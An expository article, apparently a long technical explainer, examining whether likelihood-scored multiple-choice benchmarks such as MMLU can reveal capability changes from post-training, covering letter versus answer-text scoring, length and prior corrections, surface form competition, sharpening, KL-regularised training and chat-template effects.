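# Can likelihood-scored multiple-choice benchmarks detect capability changes from post-training?

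## The claim that post-training left capability intact

Developers train a large language model in two phases. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Post-training, which is all the training after that, teaches the model to follow instructions, answer in ways people prefer, refuse some requests, and work through problems step by step. It can also damage capabilities the model gained in pretraining. Researchers therefore test the model before and after post-training, often with multiple-choice questions. If the score barely changes, they commonly conclude that the model has kept its capabilities.

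OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a clear early example of this claim. OpenAI tested the base GPT-4 and a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, explained below) on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including the American law school admission test and three sommelier tests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability".

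OpenAI graded the two models on what they wrote. Each prompt began with example questions from a similar exam, including explanations and correct answers. The model then wrote its own explanation, sampled with a little randomness, and the evaluators either took the answer letter from that text or had the model pick a letter after it. OpenAI did not make the same comparison on free-response questions, because its method of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that could follow instructions.

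Scores on individual exams changed more than the averages did. Thirteen rose and fifteen fell, with an average change of 5.5 points in either direction. AP Chemistry went up 13.4 points and AP Microeconomics went down 13.3. Chance explains some of this, since several of the exams are short. The 12-point gain on the AMC 12, a mathematics contest with 25 questions, amounts to three questions. The equal averages are decent evidence against a large, general loss on exam questions answered in writing, but much weaker evidence about any one subject. According to the same report, RLHF also made the model's stated probabilities a worse guide to its accuracy, a change inside the model that the averages did not reflect.

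### Token probabilities, training methods and benchmarks

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a longer answer y after a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and call the result the log-likelihood:

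log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the answer has probability 0.1 and a log-likelihood of about −2.3. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a more probable answer.

Post-training methods differ in how they change these probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes prompts paired with reference answers and raises the log-likelihood of those answers. In RLHF, people compare answers, a separate reward model is trained to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

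Where a program can check an answer, as in arithmetic, reinforcement learning can use the check as the reward, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) maximise the expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the model's distribution over answers moves away from where it started, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

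All these methods train the model on whole answers of the kind the developers want. Unless the training data include multiple-choice exam questions, training changes the probabilities of the letters A to D after such a question only as a side effect.

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions with listed options and an answer key. The most familiar, MMLU, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects across the sciences, humanities, social sciences and professions. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly, and random guessing scores about 25%. Evaluators often put a few solved questions before each test question (five in a "5-shot" evaluation) and often use only part of the set. For example, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses 2,000 MMLU test questions, balanced across the subjects, to check whether training a model on opinions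 affected its other abilities.

An evaluator can grade such a test by likelihood scoring, which doesn't require the model to write anything. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the options are Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth. The evaluator gives the model the question, looks up the probability it assigns to each option as a continuation, and counts the most probable option as its answer. This method takes little compute and involves no random sampling. It also suits base models, which tend to continue a question in unpredictable ways instead of answering it. Implementations differ in which text they compare and how they adjust for its length.

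A capability here means something the model can do under suitable conditions, while performance is its score under one set of conditions. Elicitation is the prompting or light training that gets the model to show what it can do. If a base GPT-4 answered a history essay question with three more essay questions, it would perform badly, but that wouldn't show that it knew no history. *CapTrack* (2026), a framework for measuring what post-training makes models forget, makes a similar distinction by sorting its measures under CAN, WILL and HOW, which separates what a model can do from what it will do.

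### Retention as a number

Researchers who study forgetting need a single figure for it, and the choice of formula already settles part of the answer. Chen and colleagues train a model on one target task and compare its accuracy on M other tasks before and after. Writing A₀ for accuracy before training and A₁ for accuracy after, they define the average drop on non-target tasks as

drop = (1/M) Σⱼ [A₀(task j) − A₁(task j)]

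Each model was trained on one of three target tasks and tested on the other two, as well as on a set of harder mathematics problems and two safety benchmarks. The target tasks were MMLU, IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys verifiable instructions, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on MMLU by SFT, gained 11.1 points on MMLU and lost an average of 38.5 on the other tests. When trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the same model gained 14.6 points on MMLU and an average of 0.2 on the other tests.

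This experiment provides limited evidence about likelihood scores for two reasons. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the drop measures the effect of one further training stage, not the effect of turning a base model into an assistant. The accuracies also come from written answers rather than from likelihoods. On MMLU, the models were prompted to reason and then state their option.

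Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, use a harsher formula. Their paper proposes a training method, trajectory-mixed supervision, in which a model learns partly from answers that its own earlier checkpoints (saved versions) produced. To judge how much each method forgets, they take the change Δ on every benchmark b in a held-out suite of B benchmarks and average only the declines:

F = (1/B) Σ_b min(Δ_b, 0)

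A gain counts as zero, so it cannot offset a loss elsewhere. If one benchmark falls by six points and another rises by six, the average drop is 0 but the forgetting score is −3.

On the 28 exams in OpenAI's table, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a drop of −0.3, which means no loss, while Khan and colleagues' formula gives a forgetting score of −2.6. The first averages over everything, so a gain in one subject can hide a real loss in another. The second averages over declines, so random scatter shows up as forgetting. Two noisy tests of an unchanged model will differ a little on each benchmark, and the benchmarks that happen to come out lower pull the score below zero. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected score for an unchanged model is about −0.4 times the standard deviation of the change.

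Both figures also depend on which benchmarks they include. Khan and colleagues found that after SFT, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct's score fell from 80.5% to 42.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but only from 35.7% to 31.1% on SafetyBench. Testing on SafetyBench alone would have shown a modest loss.

### Retention claims in 2026

Many papers skip the formulas and simply compare benchmark scores from before and after training. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes four open models that were trained further to improve retrieval from long texts, then tested on HellaSwag, ARC, PIQA and MMLU. No model's average changed by more than about one point, and the paper concludes that the gains came at "no measurable general-capability cost". *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) is more cautious. It reports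 that Qwen3-4B's average on four benchmarks rose from 66.2 to 66.5 after training and takes this as a sign that general performance was largely preserved, but it also notes that MMLU fell from 72.7 to 71.3.

Other papers use a wider range of tests. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) uses seven categories of test, including mathematics, code and tool use, to verify that its training preserves general capabilities. It compares its model with a conventionally instruction-trained model of the same size, so the result bears on whether the new method reduces capability more than the conventional one, but would not reveal a loss common to both.

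Safety research also relies on such checks. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests whether certain interventions make models less misaligned, but the better-behaved models might simply have become less capable. To address this, the paper reports eight benchmarks, on which most scores fall within a narrow range. It claims only that catastrophic degradation is not an obvious explanation, which is about as much as those scores can support. If the benchmarks missed a loss of capability, readers could mistake that loss for better alignment.

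These suites mix scoring methods, and several of their tests require written answers. Likelihood scoring is now used mainly in research with open-weight models, because evaluators can download and run these models and see every token probability. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small model trained fully in the open, scores the model's base checkpoint under OLMES, an evaluation standard with two question formats that both rank the options by probability. On most tasks, the paper reports the better of the two results.

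Likelihood scoring is rarely possible with closed models. It requires the probability of each answer option, which the evaluator supplies, but a chat interface normally returns only text the model generates. The *Chat Templates* guide of lm-evaluation-harness, a standard open-source testing tool, therefore restricts log-likelihood tasks such as MMLU to "completion" interfaces, which accept raw text, and excludes interfaces that accept only a list of chat messages. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes a setting that returns log-probabilities, but only for the tokens in the model's reply.

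If a reply began with the bare letter, an evaluator could in principle still compare A, B, C and D by asking for the most probable alternatives at that position. Evaluators can't do this with OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, unlike GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, have no setting that turns reasoning off.

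### The retention argument and its mirror image

All these claims rest on an argument that their authors seldom write out. Call the whole route from question to score the scoring path: the prompt, the chat format, the position at which the evaluator looks up probabilities, any correction for length, the extraction of an answer from text. Then the argument runs:

1. The scoring path measures the model in the same way before and after training.
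2. What it measures tracks the capability in question.
3. A loss large enough to matter would have moved the score.

Therefore an unchanged score shows that the model retained the capability.

The reasoning is valid, but its premises may not hold in a given case. The measurement can change even when the test doesn't. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) leaves MMLU out of one of its figures because Gemma, Google's open-weight model, began its answers in prose and was cut off by the task's short limit on answer length. If post-training taught a model to explain itself before answering, the same limit would lower its score even though its knowledge was intact. Likelihood scoring has no reply to cut off, but a similar problem arises when post-training makes a model more likely to begin with "The answer is", because that leaves less probability for a bare letter.

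MMLU scores support narrow claims about capability better than broad ones. MMLU tests whether a model can pick the right answer out of four, which is close to testing factual knowledge of its 57 subjects. "General capabilities" also include drafting a contract and debugging a program. An MMLU score is evidence about those only if we assume that post-training raises or lowers such abilities together, as increasing model size tends to raise them together.

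*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports no measurable shift on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but notes that its runs have limited precision. On 500 questions, the smallest Gemma model went from 80.8% to 77.4% after the intervention, with a 95% confidence interval of −8.4 to +1.6 points for the change. The data are therefore compatible with a true loss of eight points, which few people would describe as leaving capability intact.

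Researchers also reason in the opposite direction, from a changed score to a changed capability. This argument needs the same assurances about sameness and tracking, but its last premise is that only a change in the capability would have moved the score this far. When Khan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, its accuracy on those problems rose from 48.1% to 62.4% while its ARC-Challenge accuracy fell from 66.9% to 45.2%. They describe the fall as a collapse of retention. It is far too large to be chance, but the model could have produced the same score by losing its understanding of school science or by starting to answer in a form that the scoring path handled badly.

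Inferring a capability change from a changed score risks a false alarm, because the score can change when the capability has not. Inferring intact capability from an unchanged score risks a missed loss, which is a decline in capability that the score does not reflect. An insensitive benchmark raises few false alarms because its score rarely changes, but for the same reason it is likely to miss real losses.

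The two distortions can also cancel out. Suppose a model loses three points' worth of knowledge in post-training but gains three points by getting better at handling the exam format. Its score does not change, so the researcher reports that it retained its capability. OpenAI recognised this danger for free-response questions, where it suspected that its method favoured the model trained to follow instructions. For the multiple-choice exams, it supplied worked examples, which should have narrowed the base model's disadvantage, but it did not report how much of that disadvantage remained.

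## How likelihood scoring picks an answer, and what training can change

The retention argument holds only if the scoring method measures the model the same way before and after training. Whether likelihood scoring does this depends on which probabilities the evaluator compares.

In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options with labels and ends with a cue such as "Answer:". The evaluator compares the probabilities that the next token is A, B, C or D. In answer-text scoring, often called cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probability of each option's full text. For the question about Australia's capital, letter scoring compares "B" with the other three letters, while answer-text scoring compares "Canberra" with "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth". The hybrid form lists the options in the prompt but compares their full text.

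Letter scoring requires the model to connect its answer to a label, which is a separate skill. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tracked the MMLU scores of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424, during pretraining. Its letter scores stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its answer-text scores were already informative. After that, the letter scores rose above the answer-text scores, which levelled off.

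Answer-text scoring doesn't need this skill, but the prompt doesn't list the alternatives, so the model can't properly handle an option like "none of the above". Strong models also score much lower this way. Gu and colleagues measured Llama 3 70B at 93.7% on ARC-Challenge when scored by letter and 69.0% when scored by answer text.

### Four formulas for an option's score

Let q be the prompt and a an option with n tokens and c characters. Evaluators use four scores based on its log-likelihood, log P(a | q):

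- raw: log P(a | q)
- per token: log P(a | q) / n
- per character: log P(a | q) / c
- prior-corrected: log P(a | q) − log P(a | u)

In the last formula, u is a neutral prompt such as "Answer:" with no question before it. The score, usually called pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raises the option's probability.

In letter scoring, every option is a single token and a single character, so the first three formulas pick the same answer. In answer-text scoring, they often disagree. Each extra token lowers the raw score, so long options tend to lose. Dividing by length counters this, but the answer picked can depend on the unit of length. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that lm-evaluation-harness reports the raw result as "acc" and a per-byte result, which is close to per-character, as "acc_norm". The harness leaves out the per-token score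 because two models that split text into tokens differently could give every string the same probability and still receive different scores.

Each correction favors some answers over others. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length frequently over-corrects and creates a bias towards long answers. He proposes a replacement with an explicit prior over answer length. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested length and prior corrections on models that take images as well as text. Both corrections helped when the right option was shorter and hurt when it was longer, so the average gain was small or negative.

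### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) makes the case for prior correction. One of its examples asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model might put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is the right idea but isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so "puddle" can score higher. Different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability, and the evaluator counts only the listed wording.

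Prior correction reduces this problem by comparing each option's probability after the question with a baseline, its probability without the question. "Whirlpool bath" is improbable after the question, but far more improbable without it. Holtzman and colleagues estimated the baseline with a short phrase suited to each task, and tested the formulas on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models across 16 sets of questions. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% raw, 43.8% per token and 58.0% prior-corrected. But on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, the same model scored 57.6% raw, 77.2% per token and 53.5% prior-corrected, and on ARC-Easy the raw score was the highest of the three.

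To test whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed COPA, a benchmark of causes and effects. They placed each candidate first and scored the same fixed sentence after it, instead of scoring the two candidates as endings, so there were no wordings to compete. Their results only partly support their conclusion that competition was the primary reason for the low raw scores. Raw accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest, which went from 85.2% to 83.6%.

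*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows when competition from other wordings can affect which option wins. If the listed options have a total probability of M, other wordings can have at most 1 − M. When that is smaller than the gap between the top two options, reallocating it can't change the winner. For example, suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms for "puddle", adding it would raise "puddle" only to 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win.

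Listing the options in the prompt pushes M close to 1. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt also included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of questions for instruction-tuned models. Prior correction then had little to fix, and it generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models. They recommend scoring base models by answer text with a correction, and instruction-tuned models by letter without one.

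That advice causes a problem for a retention test, because following it means using different measures before and after training. Applying a single rule to both checkpoints instead puts one of them at a disadvantage. The OLMES standard has a similar weakness in before-and-after comparisons because it reports the better of a model's letter and answer-text scores. If post-training teaches a small model to handle lettered options, the reported figure may be an answer-text score before training and a letter score after it.

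### How much the choice of scoring matters

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that LLaMA-65B's MMLU score was far below the one its developers had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the scoring code. The original MMLU code used letter scoring. The leaderboard used an early version of lm-evaluation-harness, which scored each letter together with the full text of its option. A third implementation, from Stanford's HELM project, had the model generate an answer and checked whether it was the right letter.

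LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the harness. Falcon-40B trailed it by 7.8 points with the original code but led it by 3.9 with the harness. Weak models scored higher with the harness than with the original code, and GPT-NeoX-20B rose from 26.2% to 33.3%. The three prompts also differed slightly in wording, so scoring may not explain the whole difference. Hugging Face pointed out that someone who had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly and compared its harness score with the published one would have thought the training had failed.

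Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, made a cleaner comparison. They tested 11 models on all 14,042 MMLU test questions, without worked examples, using letter, hybrid and answer-text scoring. The letter and hybrid prompts were identical, so only the scored text differed. Switching from letter to hybrid scoring lowered every model's accuracy, by 4.0 to 16.6 points, and reversed the order of 8 of the 55 pairs of models. Switching from letter to answer-text scoring lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 24.1 points and reversed 13 pairs.

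Alzahrani and colleagues were studying leaderboards, but their 11 models include four base models alongside post-trained versions of each. Subtracting the scores shows what each rule would have implied about post-training:

| Base model and post-trained version | Letter | Hybrid | Answer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | +4.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Llama 2 13B and its chat version | +1.0 | −4.7 | −0.2 |
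| Llama 2 70B and its chat version | −4.3 | −7.9 | −2.4 |
| Mistral 7B and its instruct version | −6.1 | −3.7 | −2.2 |

The standard error of each difference is at most about 0.6 points, so chance can't explain the larger ones. For Llama 2 13B, letter scoring suggests a small gain, hybrid scoring a clear loss and answer-text scoring no change. The gap between scoring rules is wider on ARC-Challenge, where the 7B chat model scored 15.2 points above its base by letter and 2.0 points below it by answer text. The models and questions were the same under both rules, so at least one rule is affected by something other than science knowledge.

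One candidate is letter bias, a tendency to favour a particular label whatever the question. Alzahrani and colleagues retested the models with every correct answer moved to the same position. With all the correct answers at A, the Llama 2 7B base model scored 66.4% and the chat model 30.8%. With all of them at B, the base model scored 30.4% and the chat model 69.4%. Post-training had evidently changed which letter the model preferred. In this case it also made the bias larger, raising the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions from 8.5 points to 16.1. Under hybrid scoring, the chat model's standard deviation fell to 3.5 points.

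Evaluators can measure this bias separately for each checkpoint. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) sets aside 5% of the questions, rotates the options through the positions, and averages the probability the model gives each letter. Since the right answer appears in every position, an unbiased model should give each letter about the same average probability.

The most systematic recent evidence comes from *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, October 2026), which evaluated 26 models on 80 tasks. The models had 2 billion parameters each and differed only in the Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text used to train them. Two reasonable set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, with a Kendall's τ of −0.6 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones). The model trained on one text collection ranked first under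 one set-up and last under the other. The set-ups differed in five respects, including how they combined tasks, so scoring answer text rather than letters explains only part of the disagreement.

Qian and colleagues then compared set-ups that differed in a single choice, judging each by whether its scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance, and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Answer-text scoring won 76% of its comparisons for the small models and 61% for three larger ones of 7 to 9 billion parameters, while letter scoring won 20% and 38%. They treat the effect of size as suggestive because it rests on only three larger models.

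All of these were base models, and the criteria suit pretraining better than they suit a retention test. A rule that shows steady improvement is desirable when the model is known to be improving, but we don't know in advance whether post-training has improved it. The measure that did best in the study, the probability of the correct option taken alone, would be a particularly poor choice because it would fall if post-training only taught the model to answer in full sentences.

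### Sharpening can change an answer-text choice

Sharpening concentrates a probability distribution on its most likely outcomes. In its simplest form, it raises the probability p of every possible next token to a power α greater than 1, then divides by the total Z so that the results add up to 1:

p′(t) = p(t)^α / Z, where Z = Σₛ p(s)^α

Sampling text at a lower temperature does exactly this. Real post-training is less uniform, but measured changes in calibration suggest it often makes models more confident, so the simple case is worth working through.

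Letter scoring compares all the options at one position, so they share the same normalizing constant Z. Raising their probabilities to the same positive power keeps them in order. If A has a probability of 0.4 and B has 0.3, squaring changes their ratio from 4:3 to 16:9, but A still ranks higher. Uniform sharpening can therefore make a model badly overconfident without changing any letter-scored answer.

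Answer text is different because the second token of one option follows a different first token from the second token of another. Each position has its own Z, and the sharpened score of a whole option is

log P′(a | q) = α log P(a | q) − Σₜ log Zₜ(a)

The first term preserves the ranking, but the second depends on how the remaining probability was spread among the alternatives to each of the option's tokens, which has nothing to do with how good the option was.

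Suppose options X and Y have two tokens each, and both first tokens have a probability of 0.3. X's second token has a probability of 0.45, and one other token has the remaining 0.55. Y's second token has a probability of 0.40, and sixty other tokens have 0.01 each. Likelihood scoring picks X, because 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 is higher than 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12.

Now square every probability and rescale. The two first tokens stay equal to each other. The second tokens become

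X: 0.45² / (0.45² + 0.55²) = 0.2025 / 0.505 ≈ 0.40

Y: 0.40² / (0.40² + 60 × 0.01²) = 0.16 / 0.166 ≈ 0.96

Y now wins by a factor of about 2.4. Sharpening eliminated Y's many weak rivals but strengthened X's single strong one. That rival could be a paraphrase of X, in which case sharpening has made surface form competition worse. Dividing by the number of tokens wouldn't help, since both options have two.

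The result depends on sharpening each token's distribution separately. If training instead raised the probability of every complete response to the same power, all responses would share one normalizing constant, Z, and their ranking by raw likelihood would not change.

### Preference training can change it too

Reinforcement learning usually rewards good responses while penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of a response y, π(y) the new probability, and R(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

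Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence, and β sets how strongly it counts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal solution in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add a multiplier λ for that constraint. Differentiate with respect to π(y) and set the result to zero:

R(y) − β (log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

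Solving for log π(y) gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + constant

or, equivalently, π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β). Training multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this optimum is unique, and notes that the same formula is known in statistical physics as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. DPO is built on the same formula.

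For two options a and b, the constant cancels:

log [π(a)/π(b)] = log [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

If the two options earn the same reward, their order can't change. If they don't, the reward gap is divided by β and added to the log-probability gap, so when β is small, a slight preference has a large effect. Suppose the correct option leads by 0.5 nats (units of natural logarithm), making it about 1.65 times as probable as its rival, and the reward favours the rival's style by 0.1, perhaps because it is more politely worded. With β = 0.1, the rival gains 1 nat and now leads by 0.5. Any reward gap above 0.05 in the rival's favour would have reversed the order. The evaluator would then record a change from a right answer to a wrong one, even though the reward gap came only from style.

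The formula applies to complete responses, while letter scoring uses only the first token. The new probability of starting with "B" is the old probability multiplied by the average of exp(R/β) over everything the starting model might write after "B", then rescaled. If explanations that begin with "B" earn about the same reward as those that begin with "C", the two factors nearly cancel, and the relative probabilities of the letters barely change. Rewarding polite wording is therefore more likely to distort answer-text scores than letter scores.

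Even with equal rewards, training can also change some answer-text scores. Suppose training favours full sentences, and all the bare options become less probable by the same factor. Their raw ranking stays the same, but their length-corrected ranking can change. For example, a 10-character option with a log-likelihood of −6 scores −0.60 per character, which beats a 20-character option with a log-likelihood of −13, at −0.65. If both lose 4 nats, they score −1.00 and −0.85, and the longer option wins because its loss is divided by more characters.

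Prior correction does better here. A loss shared by all the options shifts their scores equally, and a preference for one option's wording cancels if it is equally strong after the neutral prompt. But training might not affect the two prompts alike, since the neutral prompt looks nothing like a normal request. The evaluator also has to measure the options' probabilities after the neutral prompt again at each checkpoint.

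### How far real training is from the ideal

These calculations prove that training can change likelihood-scored answers without any loss of knowledge. They don't predict how many answers real training will change, because real training doesn't reach the optimum.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that a model's shortfall from the best possible objective value equals β times the KL divergence from the model to the ideal one. With β = 0.1, a model that falls 0.05 short has a divergence of 0.5 nats. Training would look nearly converged to the developer, but some of the model's probabilities could still be far from the values the formula gives.

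Likelihood scoring also tends to use the probabilities that the formula is least useful for predicting. The divergence weights each response by how often the model produces it, so errors on rare responses add little to it. If a chat model gives a bare answer text a probability of 0.0001 when the ideal is 0.00001, the tenfold error adds less than 0.001 nats but could easily change which option scores highest. The objective also averages over the training prompts, so if those don't include multiple-choice exams, the probabilities on an exam depend on how the network generalises, which the derivation doesn't cover.

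Training can also change a model more than the reward requires. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark a response as valid or invalid. The ideal model would drop the invalid responses and keep the base model's ranking of the valid ones, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. In that case, the paper's analysis predicts that training with a small β will drift towards a few valid responses, a failure known as mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward. According to the paper, the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully. A collapsed model could rank the options very differently from its base model, including options that earn the same reward.

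Supervised fine-tuning has no such formula. Its effect on strings other than the reference answers depends on the network and the data. The Llama 2 and Mistral comparisons are more useful than any derivation because they show what real post-training did to the scores. They can't separate the causes, because each model went through several changes at once.

### Which scores respond to which changes

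The table shows whether each change, acting alone, can alter the option a rule selects. A loss of knowledge can lower accuracy under any of the rules, but only on questions where a wrong option overtakes the right one, not where the right option's lead merely shrinks. Letter scoring is the least vulnerable to sharpening and changes of style, but the most vulnerable to letter bias. Changes other than lost knowledge can also affect each rule, so a changed score under any one rule doesn't identify the cause.

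| Change in training | Letter | Hybrid | Answer text, raw | Answer text, per token or character | Answer text, prior-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sharpening of each token | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preference for one option's style | Only if it favours a letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it is equally strong after the neutral prompt |
| All options less probable by the same factor | No | Only with a length correction | No | Yes, in favour of longer options | No |
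| Letter bias | Yes | Usually less, though list position can matter | No | No | No |
| Real loss of knowledge | If a wrong option takes the lead | If a wrong option takes the lead | If a wrong option takes the lead | If a wrong option takes the lead | If a wrong option takes the lead |

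## Chat formats and the place where the answer appears

Letter scoring compares all the options at one position. This avoids some distortions, but the evaluator has to pick the right position. If a prompt ends with "Answer:", the evaluator is assuming that the model will write a letter next, but after post-training it may write something else.

Developers usually train chat models on conversations in a fixed format called a chat template, in which special tokens mark the start and end of each turn and identify the speaker. The software puts a user's question into this format, and the model continues from the marker that opens the assistant's reply. In training, the next words were usually the start of a helpful reply, such as "Sure" or "The correct answer is", or the start of a refusal if the question was sensitive. In a base model's training data, "Answer:" appears mostly in exams and quizzes,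 where a letter is a likely continuation. A base model may not have learned what the chat template means. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish in response to chat-formatted prompts.

Post-training can put nearly all the probability on a single first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995 on a set of school mathematics problems, while its base model spread the probability more widely. Forcing the tuned model to start with a less probable token hardly changed how often it solved the problem. The first token, which is all that letter scoring measures, was therefore mostly a matter of style.

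*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways first-token scoring can go wrong. The most probable first token may not be an option letter, or it may be a letter that doesn't express a choice. For example, letter scoring would count "A possible answer could be C" as choosing A.

### The probability mass on the letters

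M, the total probability of the listed options, is also a useful diagnostic here. In letter scoring, it is the combined probability of the valid letters at the scored position, and it doesn't affect which answer the evaluator records. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.999 and the letters A to D probabilities of 0.0004, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.0002. The evaluator records A, just as it would if the letters had probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. But M is 0.001 in the first case and 1 in the second.

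Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this quantity option mass in *Scoring the Wrong Question* and treat a median below 0.5 as a warning. Computing it doesn't require an answer key. Cappelletti and colleagues use a similar measure, the share of questions on which the most probable token is a valid label. The two measures disagreed in only 13 of 1,024 readings by Guo and colleagues.

The ranking of the letters can still be informative when M is low. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B answered 240 reading questions, and its reply would normally have started with a bare letter. When they instead scored letters with a space in front, which are different tokens, the median M fell below one in a hundred billion. Yet the model's choice stayed the same on 96% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 72.1% to 69.6%. The spaced letters still carried information, probably because the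 model was about to answer at that position.

The outcome was worse in their main experiment, where the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted forecasts were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Three Qwen3 models nearly always answered the quoted question first, so the evaluator was comparing the probabilities of five numbers at a position where the model was about to write a letter. The resulting forecasts were no better than chance at separating questions the reader got right from those it got wrong, with an average AUC of 0.49 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Rescaling the five probabilities to add up to 1 hid the problem by making the forecasts look normal.

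A high M doesn't guarantee a good measurement either. Some tokenizers encode the space before a letter or number as its own token. If every option starts with that token, M can be close to 1 even though the first token can't distinguish the options. Guo and colleagues therefore also check that the options' first tokens differ in the exact prompt being scored.

Post-training can also raise M. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested models on problems such as choosing between "red" and "blue", and most of the chat versions put more probability on the relevant words than their base models did. A chat model that follows the requested format can be easier to score than its base model, so either checkpoint could be at a disadvantage in a retention test.

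### What the 2024 studies found

The best-known evidence comes from *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which tested six instruction-tuned models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. For each question, the paper compared the letter that had the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written reply. A fine-tuned classifier identified the choice in the reply, and it agreed with human labels 99% of the time on opinion questions.

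The study used MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues from OpinionQA. It tested four prompts on the survey questions. One asked the model to select an option, one to give only a single letter, and one to start with a single letter, and the fourth showed an example of the format. The study asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, then compared the two readings on the chosen option, the refusal rate, the distribution of choices, and consistency when the order changed.

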